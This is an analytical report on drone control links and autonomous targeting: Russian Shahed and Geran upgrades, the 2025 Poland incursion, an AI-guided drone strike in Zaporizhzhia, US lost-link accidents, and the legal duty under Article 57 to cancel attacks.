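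Since 2025 Russia has fitted many of these drones with cameras and radio links, so operators can now steer some of them during an attack. It has also removed the links from some smaller drones and, according to Ukrainian investigators, let software make the final choice of target. One such drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

### The basic Shahed: hours of flight and no way to intervene

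Nobody can pilot a basic Shahed remotely, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal's guide *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs*. The crew enters the target's coordinates by hand, and the drone uses satellite navigation to reach them. It can also navigate without satellites for much of the flight, using gyroscopes to estimate its speed, direction and position. An expert quoted in Al-Monitor's *Why Iranian drones are hard to stop* (2026) said the result is not always very accurate but is "as accurate as it needs to be".

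The Shahed-136 flies at about 180 km/h and has a range of at least 2,000 kilometres. It takes five hours to reach a target 900 kilometres away and about 11 hours to fly its full range, while a Tomahawk's longest flights take less than two hours. People on the ground therefore have far more time to discover a mistake, but they can't use that time to correct it.

If a crew member gets the second decimal place of a latitude wrong by one, the aim point moves by about 1.1 kilometres and the drone flies accurately to the wrong place. Even if a colleague finds the error ten minutes after launch, the crew cannot correct it, and only the enemy's air-defence crews can still stop the drone.

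A change at the target is even harder to handle, because the basic drone has no camera and nobody at the launch site would learn of it. Navigation faults can also go unnoticed. A drone that holds a heading one degree off will be almost 9 kilometres from its route after 500 kilometres. Satellite navigation would normally correct this, but if that fails too, there is no operator to correct the error.

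Most loitering munitions can fly only a few tens of kilometres from their operators unless something relays the signal, according to *Networking the Shahed* in the defence newsletter Luftlage. A drone that needs no operator has no such limit, though it can attack only fixed targets.

### What the added links let operators change

Some early additions may have let a drone report back without letting anyone steer it. Luftlage reports that SIM cards first appeared in Geran-2 wreckage in late 2023 and that almost all recent Geran-2s have mobile-phone antennas. The drones probably use Ukraine's phone network to estimate their position and send back their speed and altitude. Luftlage found no evidence of sustained live control over the network. Ukrainian weapons analysts quoted in Defence Blog's *Ukraine denies Shahed drone upgrade claims* also rejected reports that Russian operators were steering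 Shaheds through the Telegram app. Position reports could still show planners that a drone had gone off course, in time for them to correct the next one.

A link can also carry commands but no useful picture. Iran put a satellite-phone SIM card in a Shahed for at least one attack on a merchant ship in 2023. According to Luftlage, the connection was probably too slow for much more than status reports and new target data. An operator with that link might be able to correct a mistyped coordinate, but would not see a fishing boat pull up beside the target.

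The larger change came in 2025 with mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals to others, so an operator can reach a drone far beyond the range of a single radio. By mid-year, some Geran-2s carried mesh modems and cameras. Pryamyi's *Shaheeds with video communication* describes one downed drone with a cheap camera, probably from a security system, fixed to its nose. Analysts thought the camera might be good enough for adjusting the route and the final aim. But a fixed camera shows only what is ahead, so an operator who wants to check a side street has to turn the whole drone.

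The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 that Russia was using Shaheds with cameras and radio control to pursue moving targets. In December a Geran-2 reportedly hit a moving train near Korosten, about 80 kilometres from the Belarusian border. A hit on a moving train is better evidence of live control than a modem found in wreckage, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could hit the train only by luck.

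Operators also tried satellite internet. In January 2026, two Gerans hit Ukrainian helicopters far behind the front. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who advises the government, concluded that a satellite link had carried the commands, because no other drone was near enough to relay them (reported in Soha's *UAV tấn công tầm xa Geran phá hủy máy bay trực thăng*, 2026). In early February, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Very difficult to defeat* (2026), SpaceX blocked the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without authorisation, and Russia turned to mesh radios instead.

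By September 2026, operators were apparently steering drones over Kyiv. Russian footage shows a drone attacking an office building while sending live video. Beskrestnov said the drone was a jet-powered Geran-5 and that a second drone circled almost three kilometres above it, filming and relaying the signal.

| Version | What an operator could change in flight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Shahed-136 | Nothing | The known design and wreckage |
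| With a SIM card, from late 2023 | Probably nothing | SIM cards and antennas in wreckage |
| With a mesh modem and camera, from mid-2025 | Route, target and aim point | Wreckage, footage and a reported hit on a moving train |
| With satellite internet, January 2026 | Route and aim point | Video of two strikes and Beskrestnov's reading of it |
| Jet-powered, with another drone as relay, September 2026 | Flight path during the attack | Russian footage and Beskrestnov's reading of it |

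The equipment is well documented. Haladei (2025), in *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control*, reports that Beskrestnov had several kinds of modem from captured drones. There is much less evidence about who steered a particular drone and how, and many of the claims come from Beskrestnov alone. For example, he insists that hidden relays inside Kyiv helped guide a strike on the headquarters of Ukraine's security service. A network engineer told The Kyiv Independent that this was technically possible, but that does not confirm it happened.

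These links cover only part of the Shahed's range. UNIAN's *Дістають на 175 км углиб тилу* cites an estimate that a good chain of relays allows live control up to 150 to 175 kilometres away. A Geran-2 covers 175 kilometres in 58 minutes. If the relays end there and the target is 600 kilometres away, the operator loses contact more than two hours before the drone arrives and never sees the target.

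Each relay also adds delay and leaves less capacity for video. Airborne relays work best when the drones fly high enough to have a clear path to each other, so the link may be weakest during the final descent, as it is for small FPV drones.

None of these accounts describes a Russian operator calling off an attack. Operators must be able to do so in some form, since anyone who can steer a drone towards a train can also steer it into a field. But better control protects bystanders only if the operator wants to protect them, and operators have reportedly used the link to hit targets that a basic Shahed would miss.

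### The drones that entered Poland

Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk put the number at 21. Prosecutors later counted more than 30, which came down in 27 places. They were Gerberas, cheap relatives of the Shahed. Russia often uses Gerberas as decoys to distract air defences.

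Polish foreign minister Radosław Sikorski said that Polish and NATO air forces had concluded that the drones that entered Polish airspace "did not veer off course, but were deliberately targeted" (quoted in EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace*). A week later he said that the Kremlin had wanted to test NATO's readiness.

Russia's defence ministry replied that it had planned no strikes on Polish territory and offered to consult with Poland. It also said that the drones that had "supposedly" crossed the border could fly no more than 700 kilometres, according to Radio Tavisupleba's *პოლონეთში ნაპოვნია 16 დრონის ფრაგმენტები*, from Radio Free Europe's Georgian service. The chief of general staff of Belarus, Russia's ally, blamed jamming by Russia and Ukraine and said that Belarusian forces had shot down some of the stray drones. President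 Trump suggested that the incursion might have been an accident, which Poland rejected.

Independent evidence counts against the Russian account. Journalists and outside experts identified the wreckage as Russian. *Foreign drones over Poland*, by the Polish fact-checking group Demagog, quotes the military editor Mariusz Cielma, who put the Gerbera's normal range at about 600 kilometres and said simple changes could extend it considerably. He added that the drones in Poland carried no warheads or surveillance equipment, which made them lighter and let them fly further. The range figure therefore doesn't rule out a flight from Russia.

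It is much harder to establish whether anyone meant the drones to enter Poland. If an operator could have turned them back, a failure to do so would be evidence of intent, especially as Belarus had noticed them early enough to warn Poland. Some Gerberas carry cameras and mesh modems. But the ones in Poland lacked surveillance equipment, which suggests they had no such link. If so, Russia could not have recalled them, and its failure to do so is not evidence of intent either way.

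The large number of drones is only weak evidence that the incursion was planned. Unrelated navigation faults would be unlikely to send thirty drones into the same country on one night, so there was probably a common cause. It could have been a plan or jamming that affected the whole group.

RMF24's *Koniec śledztwa ws. rosyjskich dronów. W środku były polskie karty SIM* reports that investigators found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones, but this clue is just as ambiguous. A planner who expected the drones to reach Poland would have had good reason to install them. Polish cards can also roam on Ukrainian networks, though, so they might have been meant for a flight over Ukraine.

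Whether the drones were armed is also disputed. The Polish defence ministry said that none of the first 17 drones recovered was armed, according to Brussels Signal's *Poland rebuffs Trump suggestion that Russian drone incursion a possible accident* (2025). Two months later, Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz said that several had carried explosives (UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat* (2025)). Investigators were still waiting for expert reports on the question in March 2026, according to European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026). Unarmed drones would fit either a test of Polish defences or a batch of decoys that had strayed.

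A readable route in a drone's memory would be far more useful. Waypoints deep inside Poland would suggest that the drone was meant to fly there, while a route that ended in western Ukraine would suggest a fault or jamming. Polish investigators may have recovered such data, but prosecutors closed the case in October 2026 without identifying a perpetrator, and most of the file, including their reasons, is secret.

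The public evidence against Russia's range argument is stronger than the evidence for Poland's claim that Russia attacked deliberately. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless whether or not Russia intended it. That charge is easier to support, because anyone who launches drones towards a border where jamming is widespread, with no way to recall them, accepts that some may cross it.

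The defenders then had to stop the drones, at some risk to people on the ground. The house damaged near Lublin that night was hit by a missile from a NATO F-35 hunting the drones, according to Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026).

### Molniya and V2U: drones that lost their links

The Molniya is a small Russian fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood. The ordinary version has target-lock software, as many Ukrainian drones do. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, stresses that this software follows a contrasting or moving shape without identifying the object. By early 2026 some Molniyas also had mesh modems, according to UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones* (2026).

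By contrast, the V2U, another small winged drone, had no external link in later examples. Those that Ukraine captured in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so an operator may have been able to reach them, but those captured in October and November had no modem or other external link. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used in combat a fully autonomous drone that searches for targets with its camera and chooses among them.

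CSIS's most striking example is from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones. But V2Us still carried modems at the time of the attack, which came before the captures in June and July, so an operator might have redirected them. CSIS says it inferred from images that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings.

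As with the Kargu-2, the model name isn't enough to determine whether anyone could have intervened. A Molniya may have a pilot watching live video or no link at all, and an explosion may leave little evidence of which.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometres from the front. One was heading for a petrol station. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

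Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the forensic team told him that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a fuller Romanian version of the article, reports that Ukrainian specialists date Russia's tests of AI-guided Molniyas to May.

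The case for autonomy rests on four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Who examined or reported it | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antenna for remote control | Ukrainian air-defence officers and forensic investigators | A drone on a preset route doesn't need one either |
| Nobody detected radio signals from the group | The regional governor, the city's air-defence commander and a crew on duty that day | How the drones chose their targets |
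| There was an Nvidia computer on board | Ukrainian officials; Nvidia identified the model from reporters' photographs | Whether the computer chose targets or only helped with navigation |
| Investigators could read the computer's code and stored images | Ukrainian officials and experts | What the software did in the last seconds before the crash |

The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that no human was steering the drone, but they don't show much about what was. The drone's Nvidia computer held pictures of the terrain, which the drone used to stay on course. This weakens the argument, reported by Antena 3, that a drone following a preset route would not need such a computer. Russia has also used the same kind of computer to guide the final approach of a Shahed, where Ukrainian analysts found one, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine reportedly shoots down Russia's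 new AI-powered Shahed-136 drone*.

So the code is the most important evidence. Officials said it showed the types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they read it correctly, the drone was built to find its own target. But Kramer is reporting the officials' description, which outsiders can't check against the code.

Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, but these came from attacks before the one that killed three people, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The Russian news site Meduza notes in its summary of the evidence, *NYT* (2026), that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Nvidia's confirmation therefore covers only the two drones in the photographs. For the fatal drone, the public has to rely on the Ukrainian investigators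 who examined its remains, and their country is at war with Russia.

Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita adds the condition that the findings are confirmed. CSIS also published the report on the V2U, so Bondar's view and that report shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

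The experts also disagree somewhat about what the software did. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines were now deciding to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Both descriptions could be accurate. Humans chose the petrol station and the kind of object to attack, and the software had to find such an object and steer towards it. If there were several tanks, the software also had to pick one. Under the American directive, a weapon that makes that last choice itself is autonomous, even if it searches only a petrol station forecourt.

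### Three decisions before launch

People on the Russian side made at least three choices that led to the deaths, if the Ukrainian account is right:

1. They sent the drone to a petrol station in a city.
2. They gave it software trained to attack objects such as propane tanks.
3. They launched it without a link through which anyone could stop it.

Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming its test drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres, though it isn't clear why. People stop at petrol stations all day, so the danger to civilians was obvious before the drone took off. The question of who is legally responsible begins with these choices, none of which was a malfunction.

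The drone hit the wall of a building it could not fly around, and there were people nearby. It may also have failed to recognise a tank or picked out the wrong object, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. Nobody could correct the drone's errors after launch. Antena 3 reports that Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can record strikes. If one was overhead that day, its operator could have watched the attack drone fly towards the wall but could not have redirected it.

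A link would have made a correction possible, but the correction might not have spared lives. The collision with the building is the only one of these failures that the Russian planners would clearly have wanted to prevent. A pilot with live video might have steered around the wall and continued to the propane tanks, where the explosion could have killed more people.

A pilot who wanted to spare civilians might have had a chance to do so. Bubynets saw the drone coming and ran, so there were at least a few seconds when a camera might have shown her. That may still have been less than the 12 seconds the hypothetical operator in the first section needed. The petrol station, however, was on the map before launch.

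### Whether software could take the operator's place

Some experts see onboard AI as part of the remedy. Kramer reports that they argue weapons should one day be required to carry it, because a weapon that can detect its target can make a decision before it strikes, while an artillery shell cannot. A basic Shahed will hit its coordinates even if a school bus is parked there. A drone with a camera and suitable software could, in principle, detect the bus and abort the strike without a link to an operator.

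The argument is sound within limits, but being able to recognise a target doesn't enable a drone to recognise a reason to stop. Published descriptions of the Zaporizhzhia drone mention training to find targets, but not to break off when people are nearby. The V2U's software can reportedly recognise human activity, and in the May 2025 attack the presence of people seems to have drawn the drones in. Someone has to want the drone to stop and decide, before launch, what should make it do so.

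It would also have to work in situations the developers never saw. Kramer points out that an AI system derives its own rules from examples, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. An operator with a link might catch some of the surprises, but without a link the developers learn about them when the drone crashes. Ukraine has run its own tests of self-targeting drones in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the drones attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians.

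Minaiev told reporters that the Russians were looking for errors in their system and would fix them. They could, for instance, teach the software to steer drones around buildings, but any fix would apply only to drones they had not yet launched.

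## Aircraft that stopped obeying their operators

Nobody could have recalled the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, because it had no receiver for commands. Larger military drones have one, and their crews expect to stay in control until landing. If the link fails, the aircraft follows preloaded instructions, and the crew can no longer correct any mistakes in them.

Between 2009 and 2017, American crews lost control of an armed Reaper heading for Tajikistan, a helicopter that strayed towards Washington, and a small drone that flew from Arizona to Colorado. A Global Hawk reconnaissance drone had crashed in 1999 because it received a genuine stop command that another team had sent as a test.

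### What an aircraft does when its link fails

A drone's link has two halves. The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink carries pictures and flight data back. A crew that loses only the downlink can still send commands but can't see what they do. If the uplink fails, the aircraft begins its lost-link procedure, which usually combines several of these actions:

| Action | Purpose | Weakness |
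|---|---|---|
| Hold | Gives the crew time to restore the link | Uses up fuel |
| Climb | Clears hills that block the signal | May take the aircraft into other traffic |
| Return | Brings the aircraft back within radio range | The stored route may be out of date |
| Land or descend by parachute | Ends the flight in a chosen place | Somebody may be there |

*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of emergency instructions for the US Army's Shadow surveillance drone, gives a typical sequence for a lost link. After 15 seconds without a link, the Shadow flies to a holding point and circles there, no higher than 2,000 feet above the ground. If the link has not returned after an hour, the drone stops its engine and opens a parachute. The crew loads this sequence before launch.

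### The wrong route home

On 6 May 2017 a Reaper spent its last two hours flying a route that its crew thought they had replaced. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* explains that one crew flies the mission by satellite, while another at the airfield handles take-off and landing over a shorter-range radio. Each crew has its own lost-link route, so the airfield crew has to send the aircraft a new one when it takes over.

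1. The airfield crew took control and tried to send its route. The pilot's display showed that the ground station was transmitting, but the aircraft never received the route.
2. The pilot switched off the aircraft's satellite modem. Airfield crews often did this early so that the satellite crew could move on to other work.
3. Twenty minutes later, another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power and drowned out the downlink.
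4. Within a minute, the crew deliberately cut the uplink, as the emergency procedure required, expecting the aircraft to follow the airfield route.
5. The aircraft followed the satellite crew's old route instead and flew away from the airfield.

The old route still included waypoints that the Reaper had already passed, so it led far back into the mission area. It also kept the aircraft's short-range transmitters off until the final waypoints, a standard setting for the satellite crew. The airfield crew turned its antenna by hand, sent commands blind and got another crew to try a second ground station, but none of this worked. The satellite crew could not take over either, because only a command over the lost uplink could switch the modem back on.

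Another Reaper's camera followed the aircraft as it flew off with its landing gear down. The aircraft ran out of fuel 2 hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed and crashed without hurting anyone.

The pilot had other chances to catch the mistake. He later changed the stored route's altitude and starting point and told the crew that it was "good", but there is no evidence that he sent it again. His display could show that the station had transmitted a route, but not which route the aircraft now held. If the aircraft had sent its stored route back for checking, the crew could probably have found the error while the link still worked in both directions.

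A back-up plan can also contain errors from the start. In December 1999, operators called a Global Hawk back early because of a temperature problem, and heavy traffic at the base forced them to use a secondary landing plan. Drezner and Leonard (2002), in *Innovative Development*, report that nobody had validated that plan's taxi commands. After a normal landing, the aircraft accelerated, turned right as it would after take-off, and ended up in the desert with its nose in the sand. Planning a mission took weeks or months, and staff often planned five or more at once. The programme changed its validation procedures afterwards.

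### Fire Scout, 2010: the return that did not happen

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal. The helicopter should have followed its lost-link procedure and returned to base. Instead, it flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington, as Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reported.

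The operators switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed the helicopter at a nearby Navy airfield. They had been without control for about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*. A second station can bypass a fault on the ground, but it did not help with the Reaper in 2017 because the aircraft's own transmitters were off.

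The Navy found a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an unfortunate user action contributed, so neither software failure nor human error alone describes the accident well. The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts, corrected the software and imposed operating restrictions. It also moved the flights to Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). The move did not improve the link or the software, but it meant that another runaway helicopter would be far from Washington.

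### Regaining control without knowing it

On 8 March 2016 the crew of a Predator, an older and smaller relative of the Reaper, lost its link to the aircraft when equipment in the ground station locked up. The crew regained control while working through a checklist, but nothing in the station showed this. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Accident Investigation Released* says the crew therefore left the station's flight controls in a position that could not keep the aircraft in the air, and it crashed. Investigators also blamed unclear checklists and the distracting presence of an instructor who was not supposed to be there.

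A restored link can be dangerous because the aircraft responds to whatever the controls on the ground are set to at that moment. Something similar may have happened at Kanoya, Japan, in August 2023, when a Reaper lost its uplink as it touched down and automatically began to climb for another landing attempt. The U.S. Air Force found that the pilot did not carry out the procedure for this and that the sensor operator did not check the throttle and pitch settings. The aircraft stalled, and the pilot made the stall worse by over-controlling.

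### Shadow, 2017: from Arizona to Colorado

Soldiers launched a Shadow drone from Fort Huachuca in Arizona on 31 January 2017 and lost contact almost at once. A local search found nothing, and the Army concluded that it had probably disintegrated nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found the drone in a tree near Denver, about 630 miles away. Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reconstructs the flight from radar data. The drone flew east into New Mexico, then turned sharply north. Radar lost it after about 400 miles and 5 hours 10 minutes.

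That works out to 77 miles per hour. At that speed, the remaining 232 miles would have taken another three hours, for a total of just over eight. The Shadow can fly for nine hours, so it may have kept going until it was nearly out of fuel.

Under the published procedure, the Shadow should have circled for an hour and come down by parachute. Scharre told the newspaper that the aircraft's emergency programming might have failed and that it had probably kept flying in whatever direction it last pointed. This would explain the long flight north but not the sharp turn before it. The aircraft's guidance, or a fault in it, must have changed the heading.

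According to the published procedure, the parachute will not open more than 2,000 feet above the ground. The Civil Air Patrol's radar team said the drone must have flown at 12,000 feet or higher to clear the mountains. If the version launched in 2017 had the same limit, the drone was probably too high for the parachute to open during much of the flight. The limit makes sense for a drone circling at its holding point, but it can keep the parachute from opening on one that has climbed away.

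The newspaper did not report that any of the crew's commands got through. The Army investigated but does not appear to have published the cause or any changes it made.

### Reaper, 2009: shooting down your own aircraft

On 13 September 2009, an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding and stayed on a course out of the country. The official statement, U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), says only that a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring the Reaper down in a remote area.

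Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) relays a New York Times account of the incident, based on files leaked later. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, commanders sent an F-15E fighter to stop the Reaper before it reached Tajikistan. The fighter's missile hit the engine. The crew then regained control at the last minute and steered the damaged aircraft down. It hit a mountainside and harmed no civilians.

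The Air Force said it did not know why control failed and would investigate (Harwood, *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*), but no finding or resulting change seems to have become public. It's also unclear why the lost-link procedure did not turn the aircraft round. The procedure may never have started, as happened when a Predator lost its satellite link over Turkey in August 2017 and did not attempt its emergency route (C4ISRNET, *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017*). Alternatively, the Reaper may have been following a bad route.

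The fighter could intervene without a link to the Reaper. It was available because an American air base was within reach and the Reaper took long enough to approach the border.

### Global Hawk, 1999: a stop command from the wrong team

Flight termination deliberately ends a flight, often by destroying the aircraft, and is a last resort when the aircraft is about to leave its safe area. On American test ranges, a range safety officer watches the flight and decides whether to terminate it (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025, *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*). Termination normally uses its own receiver, so it can still work when the ordinary controls fail.

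On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk was flying at 41,000 feet over China Lake in California. At Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, a team preparing for later Global Hawk flights tested the termination command, unaware that one was in the air. The aircraft received the signal and, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, shut down its engine, erased its classified data, set its flaps for a spiral and dived into the desert. Nobody was hurt. The crash destroyed a $45 million aircraft and the programme's only complete set of sensors.

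Drezner and Leonard note that the aircraft "responded exactly as designed" and that no human, on board or on the ground, could have disregarded the termination command. The operators could send such a command themselves, but they had no way to reject one from somebody else.

The height of the flight made the mistake possible. These signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a higher aircraft can receive them from further away. A common approximation for the distance is:

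range in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × √(height in metres)

Radio signals can reach an aircraft from about 100 kilometres away when it is at 2,000 feet, and from about 460 kilometres away when it is at 41,000 feet. Norris, who interviewed the programme's manager, reported that the signal came from more than 250 kilometres away. But FlightGlobal (2000) reported that the Air Force required teams to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area, and the two ranges were in different areas.

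People also missed a chance to prevent the accident. The contractor had aborted the flight on Friday and rescheduled it for Monday. According to the official investigation, the contractor did not follow the notification procedures. Some participants told Drezner and Leonard that the contractor had followed them, but that the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave that day.

The Air Force changed its frequency procedures and modified the aircraft's termination system. The accident also helped prompt work on encrypted termination commands. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes a common older system that recognised a simple sequence of three tones. Edwards Air Force Base and the neighbouring NASA facility accepted the encrypted replacement for use in March 2010, eleven years after the crash. Encryption alone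 might not have saved the Global Hawk. The Nellis team was preparing to fly the same type of aircraft, so the two teams would also have needed different keys or addresses.

Engineers have to guard against termination equipment failing when it is needed and against it activating by mistake. Agte and colleagues cite a standard that requires the equipment to be 99.9% reliable, with 95% confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Yet a receiver could pass all of those trials and still destroy an aircraft by responding to the wrong transmitter. The standard covers only the first kind of failure, so false activation needs separate tests.

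A termination system can also act without a command. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an electrical failure cut off all communication with a Predator near Balad, Iraq, and the aircraft then started its termination routine, stopped its engine and went into a spin.

Agte and colleagues want military test ranges to adopt onboard systems that decide whether to end a flight, like those already used on some space rockets. The aircraft compares its position with boundaries that planners load beforehand. This removes the need for a radio signal from the ground and the danger of receiving somebody else's signal. But a wrongly drawn boundary could make the system destroy a healthy aircraft. Designers therefore add checks on the boundary data and let the system arm itself only in certain phases of flight.

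### Link failure or operator error?

Accident statistics do not clearly separate cases where the aircraft stopped obeying its operator from other accidents. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of Shadow accidents in fiscal years 2019 to 2021 to human error. The other 60% would include everything from engine trouble to lost links. Between 2017 and 2021, the Shadow fleet's annual flying fell from 77,286 hours to about 30,700, while the rate of accidents in two of the Army's severity classes nearly doubled. Less practice may have contributed to the increase, though these figures can't prove it.

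Individual investigations show why the categories overlap. In January 2023, a contractor's pilot made an error that broke the connection to a Reaper in California, according to Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A Reaper crash*. The Reaper lost in May 2017 suffered radio interference, but it would probably have stayed near the airfield if it had received the correct route. Counting that accident only as a link failure would leave out the error that made the failure so serious.

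Other losses had little to do with the link, which lets an operator send commands but not repair damaged hardware. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that a Reaper crashed there in December 2024 because its propeller came off. Investigators traced another crash, on 31 August 2025, to a damaged wire. The crew was still flying that aircraft, White (2026) reports for the military news site Task & Purpose.

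### From accidents to combat

White also reports that roughly 40 Reapers have crashed since the United States stepped up hostilities with Iran in 2025, and that enemy fire brought down most of them. Accident reports therefore cover only a small part of wartime losses. They also don't give a reliable rate for link failures, because a drone that loses contact, flies home and lands normally rarely makes the news.

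These cases are much better evidence of how things go wrong. An aircraft can store the wrong route, or a crew can regain control without noticing, with or without enemy fire. Two of the aircraft described here, the Reaper in 2009 and the Predator in March 2016, were on combat missions, though there is no public sign that an enemy caused either loss.

War would make such failures harder to handle and investigate. An enemy can choose when to interfere and can disrupt many links at once, whereas accidental faults mostly affect one aircraft at a time. In May 2017, investigators had data from both ground stations and could interview the crew. Four months later, the Air Force lost a Predator after its link failed. The *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* could not establish why the link had failed, and nobody found the wreckage. Investigators may usually face similar gaps in the evidence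 after a battle.

Accidents with reconnaissance drones are also weak evidence of what planners would choose for a weapon. The Army could program a Shadow to come down by parachute because it risked only the aircraft. Manufacturers of drones with target lock chose instead to let the attack continue without the link.

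## The duty to cancel an attack when the weapon cannot be recalled

A drone with target lock can lose its radio link and still complete an attack that its operator would have a legal duty to stop if the link worked. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The article does not mention radio links or abort commands, so lawyers have to work out what the duty means for a weapon that nobody can recall.

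### What an attacker must do

Article 57 opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, then lists precautions for attacks. Three of them matter here:

1. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
2. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid harming civilians or at least to minimise the harm.
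3. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack has to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. It also has to stop if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Those circumstances can change during a long flight. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way, and the army may have returned it to its owner before a slow drone arrives.

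Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that attackers must use the most effective means reasonably available to them to verify a target, and that a commander who is in doubt must find out more before attacking. Verification doesn't require the latest reconnaissance equipment. If time passes between the planning and the attack, someone must check that nothing has changed. The planners at Minab relied on a record that was years out of date.

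The duty to cancel does not arise every time a civilian comes near a target. An operator may see one person walking past a large ammunition depot and lawfully conclude that the expected harm is not excessive. But if the munition can circle for a minute until the person has gone, the duty of constant care is a strong reason to wait.

Quéguiner gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April, after several attacks on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO called off the attacks. In the second, a pilot who had launched a weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods. This is a rare public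 account of a successful "shift cold", as such a diversion is called, though it comes from a NATO press briefing.

### What "feasible" means, and whom the rules bind

The ICRC defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. When Britain signed the Protocol, its interpretation expressly mentioned circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. According to Quéguiner, this wording seemed to let armies put their own interests ahead of civilians' safety. Britain added humanitarian considerations to its interpretation when it ratified the Protocol.

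Article 57(2)(b) does not contain the word "feasible", so read literally, it requires an attack to stop once the problem is apparent, however hard that may be. Customary law, the practices that states follow because they regard them as binding, has a parallel rule. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists it as Rule 19, which requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC describes the treaty duty in the same way. The difference in wording probably has little effect on a crew that can no longer control its weapon, since no rule can make them do the impossible.

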